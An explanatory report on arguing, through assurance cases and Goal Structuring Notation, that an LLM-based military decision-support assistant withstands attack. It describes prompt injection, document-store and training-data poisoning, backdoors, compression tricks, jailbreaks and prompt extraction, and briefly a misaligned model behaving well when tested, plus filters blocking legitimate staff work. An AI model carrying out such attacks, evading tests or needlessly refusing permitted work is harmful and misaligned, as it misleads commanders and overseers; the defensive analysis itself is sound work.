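# Arguing that a large language model used in military decision support can withstand attack

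## What is being assured, and what is an assurance argument?

A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. Armed forces now use LLMs for decision support, in which software informs or recommends and a person decides. Staffs use them to condense intelligence reports, search document collections, draft briefs and compare courses of action. This advice is worth attacking because an enemy who can insert false information into a headquarters' summary, or move the better plan to the bottom of a list, can mislead commanders in ways that once required double agents and dummy tanks. Before officers rely on the software in war, somebody has to give reasons for believing that it will hold up when an enemy tries to make it fail. An assurance argument sets out those reasons, and an assurance case is the document that contains the argument and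 its evidence.

### What armed forces use the models for

The best-documented uses are American. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is a software platform that puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map-based screen. Computer-vision models, which are not LLMs, find and label possible targets in the imagery, and the LLM is used at a later stage. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the reporter Katrina Manson that LLMs help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The BBC's sources described two more tasks, identifying potential targets and compiling one-page briefs for the chain of command, in a report republished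 by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

When the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026, the LLM inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon has acknowledged this use. In March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, discussed replacing the Anthropic products then used in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). By September Stanley was crediting Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and a colleague said it had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

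It is much less clear how much of this was Claude's work. A commentary in War on the Rocks says Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But the officials' figures are for the whole platform, and *AI in Iran* (2026), from the market-analysis firm Forecast International, says the belief that Claude was the main driver of target selection appears to be mistaken. It is safer to say that an LLM was one of many parts of the targeting process.

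The Pentagon has since removed Claude from Maven. It wanted contract terms that permitted any lawful use, Anthropic held out for limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute was about permitted uses, although the label suggests that somebody had tampered with the model. Accounts of when the removal happened conflict. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Unnamed sources told the BBC that Claude was still in use inside Maven about a week before the Pentagon announced, on 5 October, that it had stopped using Anthropic products. The department gave the same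 statement to MeriTalk, whose report, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*, also covers the appeals court ruling of 25 September that lets the exclusion stand. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Michael said of the replacement models that Maven's users had seen newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and had found xAI's Grok faster.

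The Pentagon's other large deployment is GenAI.mil, a web portal for ordinary staff work. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini and reportedly had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August the department added versions of Grok and ChatGPT. Lopez, in the official news story *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, writes that the ChatGPT version supports unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administrative work. The stakes look lower than in targeting, but planning and logistics papers also shape operations. Some managers push staff hard to use the tools. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product they have not run through AI at least once.

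The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force also works with units to build smaller tools. In November, its leader said that an agent it built (an LLM set up to carry out a series of steps) had cut the time needed to write a spot report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. This figure comes from the task force itself and measures only time saved. It doesn't show whether the report was accurate or what would happen if someone tampered with the inputs.

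### The model, the system and the staff process

People who speak of "the AI" in such accounts may mean the model, the system around it, or the staff process that uses both. In Maven's case the model was Claude, a program that takes in text and returns text. The system is everything engineers have built around the model. CSIS describes a layer of Palantir software that connects the LLM to the platform, with tools for working on uploaded documents and for building assistants that can access an organisation's own data. The system also includes data feeds, of which Central Command's version of Maven had 179 in 2024. In the staff process, people ask the questions, check the labels and summaries, sign the brief and act on it.

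The parts are hard to separate. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that the slow removal of Claude showed that such things are "not just plug and play".

To illustrate the distinction, suppose that a military headquarters has an assistant built around an LLM. The example and all its figures are invented. The assistant reads about 500 incoming reports a day, some from open sources such as news sites and social media. It retrieves documents from a store, drafts a summary of the situation and ranks three courses of action. The assistant cannot issue orders, so a staff officer reads the summary and the ranking and decides.

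Suppose an enemy posts a false but convincing account of a collapsed bridge. The invented assistant picks it up, summarises it accurately, and moves the course of action that depends on the bridge from first place to third. The model has worked correctly, but the advice is corrupt. The remedy lies outside the model, and depends on whether the system marks open-source material as unconfirmed and whether the officer's routine requires a second source before a single report can overturn a ranking.

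An attacker who can easily steer a model may still achieve little if the system shows the original reports beside the summary and the officer reads them. The same model may also face different attackers in a portal where staff paste in travel rules and policy papers than in a system that takes in hundreds of outside reports a day. The property to be assured is that advice stays fit to act on while someone is trying to corrupt it. This depends on the model, the system and the staff process together, so a developer's test results for the model alone are only part of the evidence.

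This makes the job harder. A laboratory can test a model ten thousand times overnight, but it cannot test a tired staff officer that often, and two headquarters with identical software may have different checking habits. It also raises the question of who is responsible for the whole system. The developer knows the model, the integrator knows the platform, and the command knows its own routine, but possibly nobody knows all three.

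### Assurance, claims, evidence and context

Assurance means justified confidence that a system has a property that matters, based on grounds that can be inspected. US policy uses the word slightly differently. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, assurance means ensuring that AI technologies are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and follow law and policy. The commentary in War on the Rocks criticizes the memorandum for setting this goal without making any office responsible for it or directing money to the work. An assurance case is a way to show that a particular system has met the goal.

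More exactly, an assurance case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. A claim is a statement in the case that can be true or false and that needs support from other claims or from evidence. "The headquarters assistant is robust" does not qualify, because nobody could say what would make it false. For the invented assistant, a usable claim might run like this:

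> When an enemy can publish open-source material but cannot access the document store or the network, that material leads the staff officer to choose a worse course of action no more often than the agreed rate.

The agreed rate comes from the risk owner, the named official who accepts the risk that remains when a system enters use. The claim's context is everything it assumes: the version of the model, the list of feeds, the number and training of the staff, what the enemy can and cannot access, and what counts as "worse". Context is easy to overlook, but the claim applies only within it. If the enemy gains access to the document store, the claim above no longer covers the situation, however good the evidence for it was.

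Evidence is anything a reader can inspect in support of a claim, such as test results, an analysis of the design, records from exercises, or logs from earlier use. Whoever makes the argument has to explain why this evidence, gathered in this way, is enough to support this claim. That explanation is the part reviewers can most usefully challenge.

### Where the method came from

Safety engineers developed the approach, and much of its early history is British. After the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear sites, and operators came to justify the safety of their plants in writing. When an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case. Rail followed in 1994, when privatisation split the national railway among many companies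 and each had to show that it could run its part safely. The Ministry of Defence put the same requirement in its safety standard for equipment suppliers. In each case, the operator or supplier had to argue that the risk was acceptable, rather than leaving an inspector to find the fault. "Assurance case" is a later and broader term that covers security and other properties as well as safety.

The standard example of a flawed safety case also comes from defence. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. An argument written to confirm what its writers already believe provides very little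 assurance. Partly for this reason, writers are now expected to look for and record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument may be wrong.

Past records are a less reliable guide to whether a system can withstand attack than to the safety of reactors and railways. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from the history of similar valves. But an enemy looks for the weakest point and attacks it, so a long record without incident may mean only that nobody has tried yet.

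### Test reports, checklists and certificates

A test report records what testers did and what happened. Suppose a team plants 2,000 doctored reports in front of the invented assistant, and 14 of them change the ranking. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, is 0.7 per cent. If the enemy gets five such reports a day into the daily flow of 500 for a month, and each has the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.007)^150, or about 65 per cent. Independence is a doubtful assumption, since an enemy who learns that one wording works will send it again. Even an accurate test report doesn't settle whether 0.7 per cent is good enough. The assurance argument must address that by considering how often the enemy can try, what the officer catches and how much harm one success does.

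A checklist records that people took the prescribed steps. It works well when the people who write it know how a thing can fail, as they do for an airliner before take-off. Attacks on LLMs are newer and keep changing. A tick beside "adversarial test completed" also doesn't show how thorough the test was.

A certificate records an authority's verdict, and a reader needs to know what that verdict covers. The models on GenAI.mil are cleared at Impact Level 5, which Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes as the highest authorisation for environments that store and process sensitive unclassified data. This clearance concerns where information may safely be held. It gives no reason to believe that a model's summary will be correct when one of the source documents has been planted. An assurance case provides the reasons that a certificate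 leaves out, and an authority may well ask for one before it issues a certificate for a particular use.

### Robustness and the properties people confuse with it

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving acceptably when someone is trying to make it fail. Much of the evidence people offer for it supports a different claim.

Accuracy is how often a system is right on a representative set of cases. War on the Rocks cites evaluations from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are two years old and concern image recognition, so they have no direct bearing on LLMs, but they illustrate that accuracy is an average over the cases the testers happened to include. Being right 99 times in 100 does not protect a system from an enemy who can work out how to produce the hundredth case at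 will. A robust system can also be inaccurate. If the invented assistant always ranked the three courses of action in alphabetical order, nobody could manipulate it through its reports, but its rankings would be useless.

Reliability under ordinary conditions means that performance holds up from day to day without enemy interference, even when reports arrive late, in duplicate or badly worded. LLMs are known to make things up. On a benchmark called HalluLens, according to the same commentary, leading models gave fabricated answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual queries, though newer models may do better. An invented grid reference can mislead an officer just as badly whether or not an enemy caused it, but the remedies differ. Repeated trials on typical traffic will reveal ordinary unreliability, but an attack may depend on an input that such traffic would never contain.

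Finally, adversarial robustness is distinct from alignment. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend, and such a model could slant a ranking with no outsider involved. An argument about adversarial robustness covers what an opponent outside the system can reach. Misalignment calls for different evidence, because the model itself may be the opponent and might behave well whenever it detects a test.

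The line between an attack and misalignment is not always clear. If an enemy tampers with training data so that the model favours bad plans under certain conditions, staff officers at the headquarters cannot tell the result from a misaligned model. A robustness case has to cover such tampering because an enemy causes it. Misaligned aims that arise in training without anyone's interference need a separate argument, and a robustness case that relies on their absence should list that as an assumption.

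## How could an adversary corrupt the advice?

No system withstands every conceivable opponent, so a claim of adversarial robustness means little unless it describes the opponent. This description, called the threat model, must cover what the attacker wants, what they can reach, what they know about the system, what resources they have, and how many attempts they get. The invented claim about the headquarters assistant already contained part of a threat model, since it limited what the enemy can reach.

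### What the threat model must state

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists four goals for attacks on systems that generate text. An availability breakdown keeps people from getting timely output. An integrity violation makes the system produce output that serves the attacker. A privacy compromise exposes restricted information, and misuse enablement bypasses limits the owner has placed on the system. Corrupted advice is an integrity violation, but an enemy may also gain from an availability breakdown that delays a summary until after the decision.

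An attacker may be able to control the training data, control the model itself, control resources that the system takes in while running, such as documents and web pages, or submit queries. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the model and its training, to "black-box", where they have little more than the normal user interface.

The taxonomy's dimensions don't include resources or number of attempts, so anyone writing an assurance case has to add them. Vassilev and colleagues do warn that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, money or luck can find. The number of attempts can matter more than the quality of any one. In the invented test, five doctored reports a day gave the enemy about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in a month. At fifty a day, again assuming independence, the chance exceeds 99.9 per cent.

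A state can do more to prepare an attack than a criminal or a hobbyist can. It can practise for months on commercial models related to those that armed forces use, and attacks developed on models with public weights can also work on closed ones. It can recruit a clerk at the headquarters or an engineer at a supplier, capture a laptop with the software on it, or plant a flaw years ahead and use it once. A single success may be enough if it comes at a critical moment. It is therefore prudent to assume that the enemy knows the design, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. But the threat model also needs to limit what the enemy can do, because no evidence could show that a system withstands an enemy with unlimited abilities.

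European defence guidance gives only partial help with LLMs. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a risk guideline written for the European Defence Agency, lists evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which someone queries a model to learn about its design or training data. Its main concern is image recognition. For the invented assistant, a threat model might look like this:

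| Element | Entry for the invented assistant |
|---|---|
| Aim | Lead the staff officer to a worse course of action without arousing suspicion |
| Access | Can publish open-source material that enters the daily feed; cannot write to the document store or enter the network |
| Knowledge | Knows which model the assistant uses and roughly how the system instructs it; cannot see its answers |
| Resources | A specialist team with a similar model and several months |
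| Attempts | Five reports a day for a month |

Several of the routes below need more access than this table lists for the enemy. For those routes, the case must either widen the threat model or include reasons to believe the enemy lacks that access.

### Reports the enemy can write

The assistant's model receives the developer's instructions, the officer's question, the day's reports and any retrieved documents as one long text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security flaws in LLM applications to this mixing of data and instructions in one channel, and compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In prompt injection, someone who can write a report includes words that the model treats as an instruction, perhaps to ignore other reports on the same subject. NIST calls the injection "indirect" when the attacker never uses the system and the victim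 is the person who does.

Researchers have used this method to produce arbitrarily incorrect summaries, insert information the attacker chose, and suppress particular sources. An attacker can put the instruction in a part of the document that people don't normally see.

The officer at the hypothetical headquarters would see a fluent summary with something missing. The omission would be hard to notice because any summary of 500 reports leaves out most of their content. If the enemy wanted delay instead, the officer might see an empty answer or a request that never finishes, which at least shows that something is wrong. Engineers can reduce the risk by isolating untrusted text from the model's instructions.

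### The document store

When the officer asks a question, retrieval software converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this with the lists for the stored documents, and passes the closest matches to the model. An attacker who can add documents needs text that the software will retrieve and that will steer the answer. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending such stores, credits Zou and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration of such an attack, PoisonedRAG. With five planted documents per question, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, and the attacker needed access only to the store.

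The phrase "per question" matters because the attacker has to guess what people will ask. That may not be difficult at a headquarters, where staffs ask about the same crossings, fuel stocks and enemy units every day. The 90 per cent figure may not apply to a particular system, because many systems cut documents into chunks and re-rank them before the model receives them. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) re-examines the attack under those conditions. But Vassilev and colleagues describe injected text that still works after chunking and filtering, and a method that needs only one planted document.

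A planted document can also outlast a false news item, which drops out of the invented assistant's daily feed. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that malicious content in a store can persist across queries and sessions. The officer would see an answer with a reference to a document in the headquarters' own store. Checking the source can expose a summary that an injected instruction has distorted, but here it would make matters worse, because the planted document would agree with the false summary. The headquarters therefore has to protect the store beforehand, by controlling who can add documents and recording who did.

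### Tampering with training

Developers train LLMs largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models received more text, normally about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter.

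The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. The researchers measured it by perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. It worked on the largest models even though they had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

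The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that adapts a model for use. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. An armed force that fine-tunes a model on its own documents should not expect a large number of clean documents to offset a few poisoned ones.

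The experiments do not show that 250 documents could slant a headquarters' advice. Gibberish is a crude behaviour that an officer would recognise at once as a fault. Souly and colleagues say they studied a narrow set of backdoors, and that more complex behaviour might require more data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the realistic later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a side experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account of the literature, calling continued clean training insufficient to remove a backdoor.

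Two papers from 2026 fill part of this gap. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor, which makes the model issue a malicious command when a trigger appears in its input, survived this later training. One trigger was ordinary text that can occur on the target's machines without the attacker inserting anything at the time of the attack. With this trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1 per cent. With a rare, artificial trigger, the figure for the largest model was 10.5 per cent.

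The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so an acceptance test for accuracy would have missed the poisoning. But the dose was high, at 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents of the earlier study. Hu and colleagues still recorded some successful attacks at 0.0005 per cent, or about half a million tokens, which is close to the earlier dose.

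Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied something closer to slanted advice. Their poisoned data had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival, in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. Models trained on it shifted clearly towards the favoured company. Later training on clean examples reduced the shift, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent.

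The same researchers simulated an attacker leaving poisoned text in public comment sections. They estimated that an attempt to poison a random web page has a 0.13 per cent chance of getting the text into a training set. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which a state could manage. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training. In the simulation, this removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims designed to change beliefs.

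The two papers seem to conflict on the effect of model size, since larger models were more vulnerable in one and less vulnerable in the other. This may be because a backdoor stays dormant during clean training, so there is nothing to correct, while a general preference shows up in ordinary answers and can be trained away. Neither team tested a backdoor that makes a model rank military plans slightly less accurately, and all the models tested were small by current standards. The evidence is enough to conclude that training data is a credible route for a patient enemy, but not to estimate how likely such an attack is.

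An officer using a backdoored assistant would see normal, competent work for months. When the trigger appeared in a report, the assistant's ranking would change, but its explanation would be as well written as before.

### Suppliers, insiders and secrets

An enemy with access to a supplier can tamper with a model directly instead of waiting for a developer to train on corrupted web text. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers commonly build on models made by others, and that a backdoor in such a model can persist through a customer's own fine-tuning and through safety training. Customers cannot inspect a model's weights for flaws as programmers can often inspect open-source code. Cryptographic checks can prove that a file has not changed since the supplier sent it, but they cannot detect a backdoor that was already there.

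Compression adds a less obvious risk. Engineers often store a model's numbers at lower precision so that it will run on smaller machines. Researchers have shown that someone can build a model that appears harmless at full precision but behaves harmfully once compressed. If the invented headquarters compressed its assistant to run on a field server, tests of the original model would not cover the compressed version, and the officer would see at most a notice about a routine update.

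In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user. An insider with an account might use one to obtain documents that the assistant can open and the insider cannot. The forbidden answer would appear on the insider's screen, and the officer preparing the brief would see nothing unusual. A jailbreak is a roundabout way to corrupt advice, and somebody who can edit the brief or add to the document store has easier ways. Jailbreaks matter more to claims about secrecy and misuse, so resistance to them is the wrong main evidence that the advice is sound.

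The model's context, meaning the text it is given for each answer, may include classified reports, and users can sometimes get the model to repeat that text. Vassilev and colleagues report that, with certain models and datasets, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 per cent of the hidden instructions that researchers tried to extract. Outsiders can try to extract data through prompt injection, by making a connected assistant send it to an address they control. The officer would see an ordinary answer, possibly with an unfamiliar link or image. A network with no outside connection blocks this route, though an insider can still carry the material out. Extraction doesn't change the advice, but the enemy learns what the headquarters believes and how the assistant is instructed, and can use that to target the next false report better.

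### Advice that is wrong without being harmful

Much of the work on LLM safeguards began with public chatbots, where a common fear is that a user will obtain something dangerous or offensive. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) define an adversarial attack broadly, as any input that may lead to output the developers did not intend. This covers corrupted advice, but also accidents, which the definition of robustness used here excludes. But they describe the guardrails that check a model's output as primarily keeping harmful content from the user.

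Suppose a patrol reports to the invented headquarters: "Two trucks crossed the bridge on Tuesday. Engineers have not inspected it since the flood." A fair summary would be "Bridge in use on Tuesday, not inspected since the flood." A corrupted one might be "Bridge in use, no damage reported." The corrupted summary is polite, plausible and arguably free of false statements, so a harmful-content filter would not stop it. A check can catch the error only by comparing the summary with the patrol's report.

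The same filter might well block legitimate work. Military staff papers routinely discuss ammunition, casualties and ways to destroy things, and a public chatbot's filter is designed to flag that vocabulary. A command that loosened the filter to get its work done would lose little protection against corrupted advice, because the filter provided little.

An attacker also has good reason to keep the error small, because an officer is likely to question an obviously bad recommendation. When two courses of action are nearly equal, a missing caveat may be enough to reverse their ranking, and the officer has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong. Tests that count only outrageous outputs will miss these cases. Many of the public benchmarks in the NIST taxonomy, such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, measure whether a model can be jailbroken. A good score is evidence that the model resists misuse,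 but it is little evidence that the model's summaries are faithful.

### Where source evaluation begins

An adversary can corrupt the advice without attacking the software. In 1944, double agents working for the British sent German intelligence well-formed but false reports that the main Allied landing would come at the Pas-de-Calais. German analysts understood the reports but trusted the wrong sources. The invented story of the collapsed bridge, which the assistant summarised accurately, is the same kind of deception.

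When the assistant gives wrong advice, a practical test is whether a competent officer with time to read every report it received would have reached the same conclusion. If so, the enemy has deceived the headquarters, and the remedy is better source evaluation. If the reports do not support the summary, or one report has changed how the assistant handles the others, the fault is in the model or the system around it.

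Some cases fall on both sides. NATO forces commonly grade a source's reliability with a letter and the credibility of its information with a number. If the enemy plants a rumour and the assistant leaves out its low grade, the summary can present the rumour as fact. An enemy can also publish one false story in forty different wordings. An experienced analyst might recognise that they share a single origin, while a model might present the story as widely confirmed. The careful officer in the comparison is also partly hypothetical, since the headquarters acquired the assistant because nobody has time to read 500 reports a day.

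The assurance case therefore needs a claim that, whether or not the reports are true, the software summarises their content accurately, keeps their grades, and does not treat text in one report as an instruction about the others. The intelligence staff are responsible for grading the reports correctly, and the case should record that they have done so as an assumption with a named owner. Otherwise the software team may leave false reports to the intelligence staff, who may assume that the software is catching them.

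## How is the argument built, claim by claim?

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram, with one claim in each box and lines from each claim to whatever supports it, because readers of a long prose report can easily miss an unsupported claim. A widely used notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a page in the UK Ministry of Defence's online manual for managing safety in equipment projects, presents GSN as a way to explain how the available evidence supports a top-level claim.

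### The parts of the notation

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the current definition of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, maintains the notation. GSN has six core elements. Goals and solutions can also be used as counterclaims, which attack the argument instead of supporting it. The examples in this table come from the invented headquarters assistant.

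| Element | How it looks | What it holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence | The officer notices at least four in five corrupted rankings |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a goal follows from the goals beneath it | Argument over each stage that planted material must pass |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Log of the spring staff exercise |
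| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information a reader needs to interpret the claim | List of the assistant's data feeds |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Intelligence staff grade their sources correctly |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or a strategy | Planted material has no other way to reach the officer |
| Counterclaim | Goal or solution with a dashed arrow | A challenge to any element or line | Officers in the exercise expected tampering |

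A line with a solid arrowhead runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and a line with a hollow arrowhead runs to its context, assumptions or justification. The lines must not form a loop, because a goal would then help support itself. Context and assumptions apply to their element and everything beneath it, while a justification applies only to its own element. If the top goal assumes that the enemy cannot write to the document store, every test result below it depends on that assumption, even where nobody repeats it.

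Authors often work from the top down. They state a claim and the context it needs, choose a strategy for supporting it, and give the basis for that choice. They then break the claim into smaller ones and repeat the process for each, citing evidence once a claim is small enough to check. A hollow diamond under a claim shows that the author has left it undeveloped, so a reviewer can tell unfinished work from an oversight.

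Whoever places several goals beneath another in the diagram asserts that together they are enough to establish it. This assertion may be false. SCSC stresses that GSN only documents an argument and doesn't make it true.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a well-known alternative to GSN. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from the Australian research agency CSIRO, defines an argument as the rule that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a claim. Claims and evidence mean much the same in CAE as in GSN.

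The two notations differ most at the bottom of the diagram. In GSN, a strategy can stand only between goals, so an author can attach a test report directly to a claim without explaining why the report is enough. In CAE, that explanation is one of the three parts of the notation. A GSN author can supply it by marking the line between the claim and the report with a pointer to a separate argument about how much confidence the step deserves. For attacks on LLMs, this explanation is often the weakest part of the case, so GSN authors should routinely add it.

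### Recording a doubt

The 2021 version of the standard added rules for counterclaims. A dashed arrow runs from the counterclaim to the element or line it challenges. A counterclaim without evidence puts its target in doubt, but the challenge is complete only when evidence supports it. If the challenge succeeds, the author draws a cross over the target to mark it as defeated. Others can challenge the counterclaim in the same way. The diagram therefore shows defeaters that might otherwise be recorded only in the minutes of a review meeting.

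SCSC warns that people often challenge the wrong part of an argument. In the invented test of 2,000 doctored reports, 14 changed the assistant's ranking. A critic might object that the testers sent each report only once, whereas an enemy would revise the ones that failed. The test report is still accurate, so marking it with a cross would be a mistake. The objection applies to the line between the report and the claim, because the report supports less than the author wanted. If the evidence is wrong, the team must repeat the test, but if the inference is wrong, it needs a different test or a weaker claim.

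### The case for the invented headquarters assistant

The following case and all its figures are invented. It concerns an enemy who can plant open-source reports, and it includes the limit that the risk owner has agreed to accept. To keep the list readable, each of the six sub-claims has only its main evidence and one defeater.

- Top goal: During any thirty-day campaign, the chance that planted open-source material leads the staff officer to choose a worse course of action is no more than one in ten.
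  - Context, the system: one named version of the model, a fixed list of feeds, and one trained officer on each shift.
  - Context, the enemy: can place five reports a day in the open-source feed; has a specialist team, a similar model and several months to prepare; cannot write to the document store or enter the network.
  - Context, "worse": a panel of officers who had read all the genuine reports and none of the planted ones would rank that course of action lower.
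  - Assumption: intelligence staff grade their sources correctly. The head of the intelligence section owns this assumption.
  - Justification for the limit: the risk owner accepts one in ten because the commander can reverse any of the three courses within a day.
  - Strategy: argument over each stage that planted material must pass, and then over ways to get round or repeat the attack.
    - Goal 1, threat model: The threat model covers every route that this enemy could realistically use.
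      - Evidence: an analysis that compares each type of attack in the NIST taxonomy with the headquarters' own systems, and a review by a team that did not write it.
      - Defeater: a liaison officer's account can add documents to the store, and the analysis overlooked it.
    - Goal 2, inputs: Input controls hold back at least half of the planted reports.
      - Evidence: the configuration of the feeds and filters, and a trial in which they stopped 1,040 of 2,000 planted reports.
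      - Defeater: the trial used newly created websites, but the enemy may own a news site with years of honest reporting behind it.
    - Goal 3, model and guardrails: Even with no input controls in place, no more than 7 in 1,000 planted reports would change the ranking.
      - Evidence: the test without those controls, in which 14 of 2,000 doctored reports did so.
      - Defeater: the testers sent each report once, while the enemy can practise on a similar model until an attack works.
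    - Goal 4, operator: The officer notices at least four in five corrupted rankings before acting on them.
      - Evidence: exercise logs in which officers caught 41 of 50.
      - Defeater: the officers expected tampering. On an ordinary shift they may be more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.
    - Goal 5, monitoring: After a successful attack, monitoring moves the headquarters to a safe fallback before the enemy can repeat it.
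      - Evidence: a daily check that repeats the ranking without open-source reports and flags any large change, and records of drills in which staff went back to ranking by hand within six hours.
      - Defeater: the enemy can set off false alarms and so deprive the staff of the assistant at a moment of its own choosing.
    - Goal 6, supply chain: The model, the software and their updates contain nothing that an enemy has planted.
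      - Evidence: the supplier's record of where the model and its training data came from, signatures that match the installed files, and a repeat of the ranking test on the installed version.
      - Defeater: a matching signature cannot reveal a backdoor that was in the model before the supplier signed it.

One reason to write the case this way is that a reviewer could object to almost every line of it. For example, if the case claims that the officer notices at least four in five corrupted rankings, the reviewer can ask how many officers took part, how tired they were and what they had been told.

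### Whether the six claims are enough

The claims about inputs, the model and the operator each describe a stage that planted material has to pass, so their figures multiply. With only the model to stop the enemy's 150 reports, the chance of at least one bad decision in thirty days was about 65 per cent. Input controls that hold back half of the reports reduce this to about 41 per cent. If the officer also notices four in five of the corrupted rankings, the chance becomes

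1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.007 × 0.2)^150 ≈ 0.10

This is just inside the agreed limit and leaves no margin for error in any of the three figures. But it makes one cautious simplification by counting every corrupted ranking the officer misses as a bad decision.

The formula does not include the other three claims, but it works only if they are true. An attack route missing from the threat model would add attempts that the formula does not count, and a backdoor could produce a corrupted ranking whenever the enemy used the trigger. Monitoring matters because the formula treats the 150 attempts as independent. The enemy cannot see the assistant's answers, but may see troops move away from a bridge and conclude that a particular wording worked. The enemy would then use that wording in the next 20 reports. The headquarters can limit the damage only if somebody notices the first success quickly.

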